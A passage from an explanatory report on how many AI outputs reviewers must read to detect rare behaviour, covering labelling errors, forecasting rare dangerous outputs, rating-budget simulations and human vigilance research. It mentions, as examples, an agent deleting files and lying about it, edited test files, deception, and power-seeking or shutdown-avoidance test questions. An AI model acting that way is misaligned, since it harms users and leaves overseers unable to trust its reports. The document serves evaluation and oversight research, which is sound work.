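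| Rates to distinguish | Outputs per model, perfect labels | Outputs per model, labels with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 410 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | 7,250 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 13,800 | 27,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 25 million |

The same labelling errors increase the required sample by about 40% in the top row and more than a hundredfold in the bottom row. When a behaviour is common, most flags are correct and a few false ones make little difference. In the bottom row, there are about 60 to 125 false flags for every true case.

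The table also assumes that reviewers make the same errors with both models. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more factual errors in confident answers. Suppose two models each make a certain error in 2% of outputs, but one sounds more confident, and reviewers catch 60% of its errors and 80% of the other's. They will flag 2.18% of the confident model's outputs and 2.58% of the other's. The confident model will look better even though both make the error equally often, and a larger sample will make the team more certain of the wrong conclusion.

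### Differences that no single output shows

Flagging outputs can't reveal a pattern like the earlier one, in which a model writes 210 words on average for men and 200 for women. If the length of answers within each group has a standard deviation of 80 words, the number of answers needed from each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (80 / 10)²

or about 1,000, again with 5% significance and 80% power.

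A reader would have little chance of noticing this difference. If lengths follow a bell curve and someone compares one answer to a man with one answer to a woman, the answer to the man will be longer about 54% of the time. Even with 100 answers to each group, the answers to women will be longer on average in nearly one sample out of five.

A computer can find this difference by counting words, so nobody has to read the 2,000 answers. But a person has to rate the answers to test whether the model is warmer towards some users than others, and ratings contain errors. With a reliability of 0.4 for a single rating, the sample must be 2.5 times as large (1 divided by 0.4). If the difference in warmth were as large relative to the real variation in warmth as the 10-word difference is to the variation in length, the team would need about 2,500 rated answers per group. The team could have several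 people rate each answer, which makes each average more reliable but uses up ratings that could have gone to new answers.

### Searching for patterns nobody has predicted

Both calculations so far assume that the team knows what to compare. A team that doesn't will probably compare many things. It might measure ten features of each answer, such as its length, warmth and number of warnings, and split users in twenty ways, by age, language, country and so on. That makes 200 comparisons. If the model treats everyone the same, each comparison still has a 5% chance of producing a significant difference, so the team will find about 10 spurious differences on average.

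One remedy is to make the test stricter with the Bonferroni correction, in which the team divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each comparison then has to pass at 0.025%, and the chance of even one spurious result is at most 5%. But the comparison of answer lengths would need about 2,600 answers per group instead of 1,000 to keep the same power.

The alternative is to test the findings again on new outputs. Only a twentieth of the spurious ones should pass a second time, so if each search produced 10 of them, about one would remain for every two searches. But the team has to collect a second sample, and it will lose some real discoveries. A difference that each test has an 80% chance of detecting has only a 64% chance of passing both.

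Neither remedy works well for someone who reads outputs and notices things. A person who reads 500 answers and gets the impression that the model is colder to older users may have been ready to notice many other patterns, and nobody can count how many. The impression can still be a useful hypothesis, but the team has to test it on different outputs because it came from the original 500.

### Outputs that resemble each other

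The formulas treat every output as independent evidence. Suppose a team writes 10 prompts and has the model answer each one 30 times. If each prompt either always triggers the behaviour or never does, 300 clean answers provide only as much evidence as 10. The upper limit is then 26% of prompts instead of 1% (using the exact formula, which is better than 3/n for such small samples).

Most cases fall somewhere in between. For groups of m outputs each, survey statisticians estimate the number of independent outputs that a sample is worth as

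effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same group. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outputs from different groups and 1 if they are all the same. Suppose a team collects 20 answers from each of 150 users, or 3,000 in all, and ρ is 0.1. The sample is worth only about 1,030 independent answers. So even a weak resemblance between answers to the same user can waste two-thirds of the reading. It would be much better to read one answer from each of 3,000 users.

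Reviewers can create groups of this kind too. If one person labels all of one model's outputs and another labels all of a second model's, any difference in their standards will look like a difference between the models. Collecting more outputs doesn't help, because there are still only two reviewers. Giving each reviewer a random mixture of both models' outputs avoids the problem.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

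Some prompts are much more likely than others to trigger a behaviour, so researchers can learn more from a prompt than whether it triggered the behaviour once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to predict risks in a large deployment from a test up to a thousand times smaller. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour. A prompt that produced a refusal might still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions.

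For a specific sentence, they can calculate such a small probability without generating thousands of responses, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. They multiply these probabilities along the sentence. (For responses that can be worded in many ways, they have to generate a large number and count.)

They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. Each probability p is converted to a score, −log(−log p), and the queries are ranked. Statistical theory about extreme values says that under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the type called Gumbel, for which there is a simple relationship between a high score ψ and the share of queries that exceed it:

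log(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the much smaller shares that matter in deployment.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the 1% most likely to produce the dangerous sentence each have a probability of at least one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) of doing so, and the top 0.1% have a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 halves the exponent, from −8 to −4. On the straight line, every further tenfold step halves it again, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about one in 100, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 10. Even if the model never produced the sentence during the test, the forecast is that at least one query in a large deployment will produce it fairly often.

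A test that recorded only yes or no for each query couldn't support such a forecast. After 1,000 clean responses, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the true rate at 0.3%, with no indication of how far below that the rate lies.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The predicted probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual one 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest ones.

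These are good results for such a difficult prediction, but some errors were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A developer who relied on a single forecast couldn't tell which group it was in.

The method did better when Jones and colleagues forecast how many queries would exceed a given probability, such as 50%, in cases where almost none had done so in the test. The typical error was a factor of about 6, compared with a factor of 2,000 or more for the simpler method. They also forecast the chance that a deployment would produce the dangerous sentence at least once, which is

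1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each query has its own probability. This is the formula for seeing a behaviour at least once, without the assumption that every output has the same chance of showing it. The total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the sentence.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that set up a model as an assistant for sales, medicine and other fields, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. A developer would need a forecast for questions on which no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. For those questions, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues point out that a model's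 answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended tasks.

All the forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, since attackers adapt to a model and ordinary users find new uses for it. The ten highest scores also depend on which queries were in the test, and ten may be too few to show how the most extreme queries behave.

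Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts at scales up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test, because checking them at the scale of a real deployment would have required millions or billions of queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to 2.5 billion messages a day is more than six orders of magnitude. They think the method could extrapolate that far, but a line fitted to ten points can be badly wrong at such a distance, and their results can't show whether it is.

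Human reviewers would struggle to supply the labels for this method. In the most realistic version of the experiment, the researchers generated at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and had a program check them for a keyword. A person would need 35,000 hours to read a million 500-word responses. A reviewer who wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses would also make every harmless query appear to have an elicitation probability of about 1%, and the forecast would then mostly extrapolate these mistakes.

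### When a small amount of reading is enough

Small samples can still reveal common faults. If a model flatters the user in a tenth of its answers, 29 random answers give a 95% chance of seeing it, and reading them takes about an hour. If it does so in half of its answers, five are enough. Many of the faults that make a model unpleasant or unreliable in daily use are probably this common, and a developer can find them with a few careful readers.

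For rarer behaviours, a team can read the outputs that look most suspicious instead of a random sample. Suppose 100 out of a million outputs show the behaviour, and a keyword search or an automated classifier selects 10,000 outputs that include 50 of the 100. The behaviour now occurs once in 200 outputs instead of once in 10,000. A reviewer needs to read only about 600 of the selected outputs for a 95% chance of seeing a case, which takes 21 hours instead of 1,050. With the same error rates as before, the reviewer would also flag only about 6 harmless outputs instead of 300, along with two or three real cases.

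The search in this example missed half of the cases, and the team can't tell that from the selected outputs alone. To estimate how often the behaviour occurs, it would also have to sample the 990,000 outputs that the search left out, where only one in 20,000 shows the behaviour. Targeted reading is therefore much better for finding examples than for measuring a rate. It also depends on someone having a good idea of what the behaviour looks like.

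Another approach is to try to provoke the behaviour, by searching for prompts that produce it or by training a model to show it. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find cases too rare to occur in practice, and can miss the behaviour by trying the wrong kind of prompt. They used their forecasts to choose which of two models should write the attacking queries, given a fixed budget. This choice was correct 63% of the time, whereas always choosing the model that succeeded more often would have been correct 54% of the time. The figure rose to 79% when the choice made a difference of more than two orders of magnitude.

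One confirmed case can be enough, as with the citation of an article that doesn't exist. If an investigation confirms that an agent deleted a customer's files and then lied about it, no number of harmless transcripts would change that finding, and the developer may not need to know more before deciding to delay a release.

The rate is still very uncertain. If a reviewer finds one case in 30,000 random outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 1.2 million to one in 5,400. At 2.5 billion responses a day, that is between about 2,100 and 460,000 cases a day. The team could narrow down the cause by giving the model the same prompt a few hundred more times. If the behaviour recurs in a third of the runs, the prompt is a reliable trigger, and the team can change parts of it to see what matters. If it never recurs in 300 runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit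 of about 1% on the rate for that prompt, which is still a hundred times higher than one in 10,000.

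## Simulation studies of how to divide a fixed number of ratings

A team that can collect 1,000 ratings could have one reviewer label each of 1,000 outputs, or have ten reviewers label each of 100. With N items and K ratings per item, the fixed total is N × K, so a higher K means fewer items. Labelling more items covers more of what the model does, and collecting more ratings per item shows how much reviewers disagree.

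### Two sources of variance

Suppose a team wants to know how often people would call a chatbot's responses unsafe. On average, 30% of reviewers would call a response unsafe, but this share varies between responses with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The team's estimate could be wrong because it happened to pick unusually bad responses, or because it happened to pick unusually strict reviewers. If every label comes from a different, randomly chosen person, the variance of the estimate is

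variance = B / N + W / (N × K)

where B is the variance between items and W is the average variance between people's labels for the same item. Here B is 0.2², or 0.04. The total variance of a yes-or-no label with an average of 30% is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which leaves 0.17 for W.

With a budget of 1,000 ratings, the second term is always 0.17/1,000. Changing K affects only the first term:

| Ratings per item | Items | B / N | W / (N × K) | Typical error in the overall rate | Typical error in one item's share |
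|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00017 | 1.4 points | 41 points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0004 | 0.00017 | 2.4 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.004 | 0.00017 | 6.5 points | 4 points |

When the number of ratings is fixed, collecting one per item gives the best estimate of the overall rate, but it shows almost nothing about how much people disagree over a particular response. To measure that disagreement, a team needs many ratings per item (a high K).

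Real comparisons are harder to calculate because teams rarely know B and W in advance, and many performance measures aren't simple averages, so researchers use simulations. They start with a dataset that has several ratings per item, draw many artificial studies from it with different values of N and K, and check how often the comparison between models comes out the same.

### Translation: more documents, one rating each

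In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated different ways to divide a fixed number of ratings, using ratings of machine translations. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a formula turned these marks into a score. The data covered 181 documents, with 15 systems translating from English to German and 13 from English to Chinese. Three translators rated each system's version of each document, which produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages.

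The researchers drew pairs of artificial studies from these ratings. They counted a pair as stable if every statistically significant difference in the first study appeared in the same direction in the second. If the first study found that system A was significantly better than B and C was significantly better than D, the second also had to rank A above B and C above D, though its differences didn't have to be significant. Stable ranking probability is the share of pairs of studies that pass this test. The test is strict because a pair fails after one reversal, but a pair passes automatically if the first study finds no significant differences. A high stable ranking probability therefore doesn't guarantee that a study can detect many differences between systems.

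In both languages, studies with one rating for each of n documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings for each of n/2 documents. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item when the budget is fixed.

Their data also show that reviewers can disagree about individual items and still agree about the systems. The researchers compared two translators' rankings of the systems using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For English to Chinese, tau averaged only 0.29 on a single document but 0.85 across all the documents that both translators had rated, so much of the disagreement evidently averaged out over many documents.

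Having the same translator rate every system's version of a document also roughly doubled stability for English to German, compared with assigning translations without this rule. With the same translator rating every version, a strict translator lowers every system's score instead of just one.

One rating per item isn't always the better choice, even for averages. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), a study of student essays, four ratings reached the target reliability whether they came from four prompts per task type with one human rater or two prompts with two raters.

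### Contested labels: more ratings per item

Researchers who simulated ratings of offensive or unsafe language often reached the opposite conclusion. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) compared two imaginary models that rate the same items as human raters. Model A draws its ratings from the same distribution as the humans, and model B draws from a slightly distorted version of it. A good test should show that A is closer to the human ratings.

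The main measure was the gap between the average human rating of an item and a model's average rating. With 1,000 items, distinguishing the two models took at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total. For a fixed total, more ratings per item usually helped, but more items helped more when the measure was the number of items on which each model was closer to the human average. Extra ratings make the estimated errors on an item more precise but often don't change which model is closer. For example, if the models' errors are 0.10 and 0.12, and another sample changes the first to 0.11, the first model is still closer.

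Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the approach to labels such as "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure". They fitted a statistical distribution to each of five datasets, then varied K from 1 to 500. One of the datasets, DICES, contains 350 chatbot conversations, each labelled by more than 100 people.

The best number of ratings per item (K) depended mainly on the measure. In four of the five datasets, one or two ratings per item worked best for accuracy, which compares a model's most common label with the human majority. Total variation, which compares the full spread of labels, gave its strongest results with 40 to 240 ratings per item. For DICES, 500 ratings were enough to distinguish the models when K was 80, so the ratings covered about six conversations.

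Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare the choice between more items and more raters per item to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals. Korn and Welty recommend more items for checking a model against the majority opinion and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion. They report that about 1,000 ratings can be enough.

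The case for depth is weaker when judged by how often the better model comes out ahead. Pandita and colleagues report these results for 2,500 simulated ratings based on a dataset of toxic comments:

| Ratings per item | Items | Better model ahead on accuracy | Better model ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

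For accuracy, collecting more ratings per item was clearly harmful. (The percentages below 50 probably reflect ties, which are common with few items.) Even for total variation, 250 ratings on each of 10 items did barely better than one rating on each of 2,500 items.

The researchers based their preference for high K largely on p-values. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equal. When they looked at confidence intervals instead, the best K for DICES under total variation fell from 80 to 7. Their conclusion that more ratings per item are often better than more items therefore seems too broad.

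In both studies, K is also the number of labels that each model produces for each item, so raising it reduces the randomness in the models' labels as well as in the human ones. Some of the benefit might therefore be achieved by running the models more often, which would be much cheaper than hiring more people.

### Why the answers differ

The two groups of studies used reviewers' ratings for different purposes. Riley and colleagues wanted a ranking based on average scores, and their translators followed a detailed scheme for marking errors. A second rating of the same document offset some of one translator's rating error, but rating a new document was more useful because translation quality varied from document to document. With contested safety labels, researchers may want to know whether 55% or 95% of people consider a response unsafe. A majority vote labels the response unsafe in both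 cases, and researchers can tell the two cases apart only by collecting more ratings of that response.

The imaginary models also make depth look more useful than it might be in practice. Model B is, on average, a little worse on every item, so even six conversations contain some evidence of this. Real models often do equally well on most prompts and differ on a few. If model B behaved badly on only 1% of prompts, six conversations would usually include none of those prompts, however many people labelled each conversation.

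### When the same reviewers return

The simulations by Homan and colleagues and in *Forest vs Tree* assume that new people rate each item. In practice, one reviewer usually labels many items and may be strict or lenient throughout. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, compared the two situations by resampling actual labels from DICES. They either drew a new set of people for each conversation or drew one set and used their labels for every conversation.

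With 1,000 ratings and a measure similar to total variation, the best number of ratings per conversation (K) was 40, across 25 conversations, when the simulation drew new reviewers for each conversation. It was 100, across 10 conversations, when the simulation tracked each reviewer across conversations. The optimum could be higher than 100, which was the largest K tested. The study also tested K only in steps of 20 in this range and repeated each simulation 1,000 times, so chance may have influenced which value came out best.

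In the worked example, the best K is higher when the same K people label every item and differ in strictness. Suppose their overall strictness varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which adds 0.01/K to the variance of the estimate. With one person labelling 1,000 items, the estimate would typically be off by about 10 points, almost entirely because of that person's strictness. The error falls to 3.9 points with 10 people labelling the same 100 items, but rises to 6.5 points with 100 people labelling the same 10 items. The best K is about 16, compared with 1 when every label comes from a different person.

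But the team could do better still without collecting repeated ratings. If 100 people each labelled 10 different items, the team would cover 1,000 items with one rating each, and its typical error would be only 1.7 points. The team needs more people, but they don't all have to label the same items. In the version of the DICES simulation that tracks reviewers, everybody labels every conversation, so raising K is the only way to add people. The shift from 40 to 100 therefore can't show whether more people or more ratings per item is responsible.

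This may also help explain the translation results. When Riley and colleagues collected fewer ratings per document, they still divided the documents among their pools of six or seven translators, so they covered more documents with the same number of people.

Results from a very small panel can be unreliable even when the dataset is large. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Under the standard analysis, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When the researchers treated the three people as a sample from a larger pool of possible reviewers, none did. Leaving out one reviewer changed the top model in two of the three possible cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranked anywhere from first to last.

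Sadab and Sakhawat separate the error that shrinks with more sentences from the error that shrinks only with more reviewers, which arises because reviewers favour different models. They calculate that three reviewers could never produce a reliable ranking, even with 500,000 sentences, while 27 could do so with the original 290. The figure of 27 looks optimistic because the models' average scores differed by less than the reviewers' conflicting preferences alone would be expected to produce. The data therefore don't show a real difference between the models that a larger panel could detect.

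### Giving up breadth for depth

A high K is a much greater disadvantage when a team is also looking for rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in 1% of its outputs, a random sample of 1,000 outputs will almost certainly include a case, but a sample of 10 has only about a 10% chance. A team that uses its 1,000 ratings to have 100 people rate each of 10 outputs will learn a lot about how people judge those 10, but will have very little evidence about the rest.

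Teams don't have to give every item the same number of ratings. Within the 1,000-rating budget, one reviewer could label each of 800 outputs, and 20 more people could then label the 10 most doubtful ones. This would show how divided people are over the doubtful outputs, but it wouldn't catch cases that the first reviewer passed without hesitation. The simulations described here compare designs with the same K for every item, so they don't test plans like this one.

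### Limits of the source data

A simulation can't include kinds of items or opinions that are missing from its source data. DICES consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, so its best K may not suit ordinary conversations or long agent transcripts. Drawing more labels from its existing reviewers also can't show how other people would judge the same conversations.

When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES down to five reviewers and repeated their simulations, the results resembled those for the toxic-comments dataset, which has five ratings per comment. They suggest the small number of reviewers may explain the resemblance. If so, the lower K values they found for toxic comments may partly reflect how few people labelled each comment, because drawing 20 ratings from five people mostly repeats the same opinions.

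Fitting a distribution to the data avoids these repeats, but researchers have to assume how a larger crowd would respond. Homan and colleagues had too few ratings per item to see how opinions were distributed, so they assumed a form of bell curve. In *Forest vs Tree*, the fitted distribution for one question about job-related tweets implies that the share of people choosing a particular answer would be about 71% for nearly every tweet, with a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. Real tweets almost certainly vary more. The researchers checked the fit by comparing the overall share of each label, which can't show whether the variation between tweets is realistic. They also say they couldn't afford to collect new ratings to validate their results.

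The required budget also depends on how much the models are assumed to differ. The claim that about 1,000 ratings can be enough comes from simulations with a fairly large difference, in which model B's label probabilities were 30% random. In the 2026 study of DICES, which tracked reviewers, reducing the random share to 20% raised the required budget from 1,000 to 2,500 ratings for the measure similar to total variation. For accuracy, it rose from 5,000 to more than 50,000, the largest budget tested.

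These studies measure whether a result repeats, but they cannot show that the human ratings are valid. If most reviewers overlook errors in confident answers, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, every simulated study based on those reviewers' labels will reproduce the mistake, and the ranking could be perfectly stable while still favouring the model that sounds more confident.

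## Experiments on people who search large collections for rare cases

The calculations of how much a team must read assume that a reviewer is as likely to catch a true case in the thousandth output as in the tenth, and as likely when cases are rare as when they are common. Psychologists have tested both assumptions on people who watch displays or search images, and neither holds reliably. If reviewers catch a smaller share of cases as they go on, a team that reads ten times as much will find fewer than ten times as many. But the experiments used moving pointers, X-rays and legal files, not AI outputs, so the results apply to people reviewing AI outputs only by analogy.

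### Detection over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines missed more signals the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed a test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. People watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank circle every second and reported the rare times it skipped a step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

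Many later experiments found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. In Mackworth's test, a half-hour break fully restored performance. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call or feedback on performance also reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

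A decline of this size would reduce the number of cases a review team catches, but not by much. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of cases in the first half-hour and 70% after that. Over two hours without a break, the reviewer would catch 72.5% on average, missing roughly one in ten of the cases that a rested reviewer would have caught.

Detection may not decline even this much when people read transcripts. Mackworth's pointer skipped in an instant, whereas a transcript stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Klein and Feltmate cite the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in view. Results for complicated tasks are mixed. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. In another, detection began to decline from the first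 signal when people monitored three displays.

Psychologists still disagree about what changes during a long watch. People might lose sensitivity, meaning they become less able to tell signals from everything else, or they might adopt a stricter threshold, meaning they notice the same things but want more evidence before reporting them. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, most of which showed some loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss could be an illusion. A stricter threshold should reduce both correct detections and false alarms, but people in these tasks make so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall. Because only the detections drop, the standard formulas give a lower sensitivity even if only the threshold has changed.

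Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in words for other kinds of animal, which led to false alarms. When the researchers compared only responses to the four-legged animals and these other animals, the threshold still became stricter but sensitivity didn't fall. Klein and Feltmate think rejecting sensitivity loss altogether would go too far, and they raise the further possibility that people stop attending for a while. The explanation matters for a review team because reviewers who have become too strict can be told to flag doubtful cases, but that instruction won't help those who have stopped paying attention.

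### Misses when targets are rare

Experiments give less support to the second assumption, that people catch the same share of cases however rare the cases are. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied searches like those of airport baggage screeners. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

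The leading explanation is that people who rarely find targets want more evidence before they call something a target, and give up each search sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made people's thresholds stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials. Few had targets in less than 1%, though much of the misconduct that worries AI developers would be that rare.

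An experiment from 2007 suggests that haste explains many of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, clothing, birds and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer:

| Images with a tool | Misses, no corrections allowed | Misses before corrections | Misses after corrections |
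|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When people could correct their answers, the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from chance. People had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. This is encouraging for AI review, where a "back" button is easy to add. But each search took under three seconds, so people had far more opportunity for this kind of slip than someone who spends ten minutes on a transcript.

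Haste of that sort is less likely to explain the results of Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 100 breast X-rays, 50 of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of a hospital's 14 screening radiologists. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read during that time had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 X-rays in one session of about three hours and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during ordinary work.

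The two settings differed in more than prevalence, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. In the later session, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and calling a healthy X-ray suspicious had no consequences for a patient. That alone could have made them more willing to report a cancer. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out an effect from the lack of consequences. Still, the study is better evidence for AI review than most laboratory searches, because experts were making careful judgments about material that stayed in front of them.

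If a reviewer's catch rate falls from 93% to 70%, as in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the team has to read about a third more outputs for the same chance of catching a case, which is manageable. The problem may be much bigger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players screening luggage in a smartphone game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At 27%, a team would need to read 3.4 times as much as at 92%, on top of the extra reading that rarity already requires.

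Unlike participants in the other experiments, players of the game looked for 78 kinds of item at once, and they missed the 30 rarest. A reviewer checking for many kinds of misconduct is in a similar position, and might become good at spotting edited test files while overlooking a kind of sabotage that appears once a year. Players had also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so they may have missed some because they were unfamiliar with them, not because they didn't expect to see them.

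### Feedback and drifting definitions

Laboratory studies may overstate the effect for people who never learn whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in threshold when people received feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, people who get this feedback are told nearly every time that nothing was there, so they learn to expect nothing. Reviewers of AI outputs are seldom told right away whether each label was correct, so their thresholds may shift less.

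Without feedback, the opposite can happen. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which people sorted items into categories one at a time. As examples of one category became rarer, people started to include items they would previously have left out, an effect known as prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer looking for deception might similarly start to flag ordinary optimism after reading hundreds of honest transcripts. If a developer then fixed most of the deception in a model, the number of flags could fall by much less than the deception did.

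The evidence for this drift in thresholds comes mainly from sorting tasks. In studies of driving hazards and blood cells, withholding feedback removed the stricter threshold but didn't reliably produce a looser one. Reading a transcript for misconduct involves both searching and sorting, so it is hard to predict which way a reviewer's threshold would move. Planning for reviewers to label some early items again later would show the direction, since a reviewer whose threshold had moved would label them differently the second time.

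### Attempts to reduce the misses

The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. The failure of paired searching is a problem for teams that rely on a second reader, because two people who both expect to find nothing can miss the same case.

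In a gentler version, researchers mix known targets into the work and tell people afterwards whether they caught them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that people missed a rare letter less often with this method. In a second experiment with two rare letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the known targets. If that holds for transcripts, planting examples of edited test files would help reviewers find edited test files but do little to help them find other kinds of cheating.

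Other researchers have tried to change how people approach the search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that both methods in its title worked. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report a cancer. A review team that used such feedback would have to read the extra false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, shorter sessions might help more than any change to the threshold.

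Planted cases can also be used to measure reviewers' performance, whether or not they improve it. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert X-rays whose correct reading is already known, as an audit. An AI team could do the same with transcripts to estimate its reviewers' catch rate, which it needs to work out what it can rule out when they find nothing in a sample. If reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted cases, their true catch rate would probably be between about 56% and 81%. The estimate would be too high if the planted cases were easier to recognise than real ones, which seems likely when someone has written them for the purpose.

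### Lawyers who thought they had found most of the documents

Legal document review resembles reading transcripts more than any image search does. Lawyers in a large case may have to find every relevant document among hundreds of thousands of pages of ordinary business writing, and the important ones don't look unusual at a glance.

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) describes searches of nearly 40,000 documents from a real lawsuit. Two defence lawyers wrote requests for information, and two experienced paralegals turned them into word searches on an IBM system. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they were satisfied. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents for each request, but on average they had found only 20%.

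To estimate what the lawyers had missed, Blair and Maron took random samples from parts of the remaining collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. They gave the samples to the lawyers without saying where the documents came from. This method did not count relevant documents elsewhere in the collection, so the lawyers had probably found less than 20% of all relevant documents.

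The lawyers' confidence is understandable because 79% of the documents they received were relevant. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 relevant documents and a search returns 250 documents, of which 200 are relevant. The reader finds that four in five are relevant but never sees the other 800 relevant documents. Similarly, an AI team that searches its transcripts for "cheat" or "hack" may find many real cases without seeing how many the search missed.

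Blair and Maron blame the low figure on the difficulty of guessing which words the relevant documents contained. To check whether the paralegals were the problem, they also had a lawyer search directly for five of the requests. The lawyer found 15% of the relevant documents on average and the paralegals 11%, a difference that chance could explain.

The study covers one lawsuit and two lawyers, and its 20% figure is for word searches, not reading. Salton (1986), a researcher on text retrieval, considered the IBM system typical of the best then in use but thought that better weighting of search terms might improve the results. Modern tools can also search by meaning. The 20% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to AI transcripts, but the gap between what the lawyers found and what they believed they had found doesn't depend on 1980s software, because people who see only the results of a search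 have very little evidence for judging what it missed.

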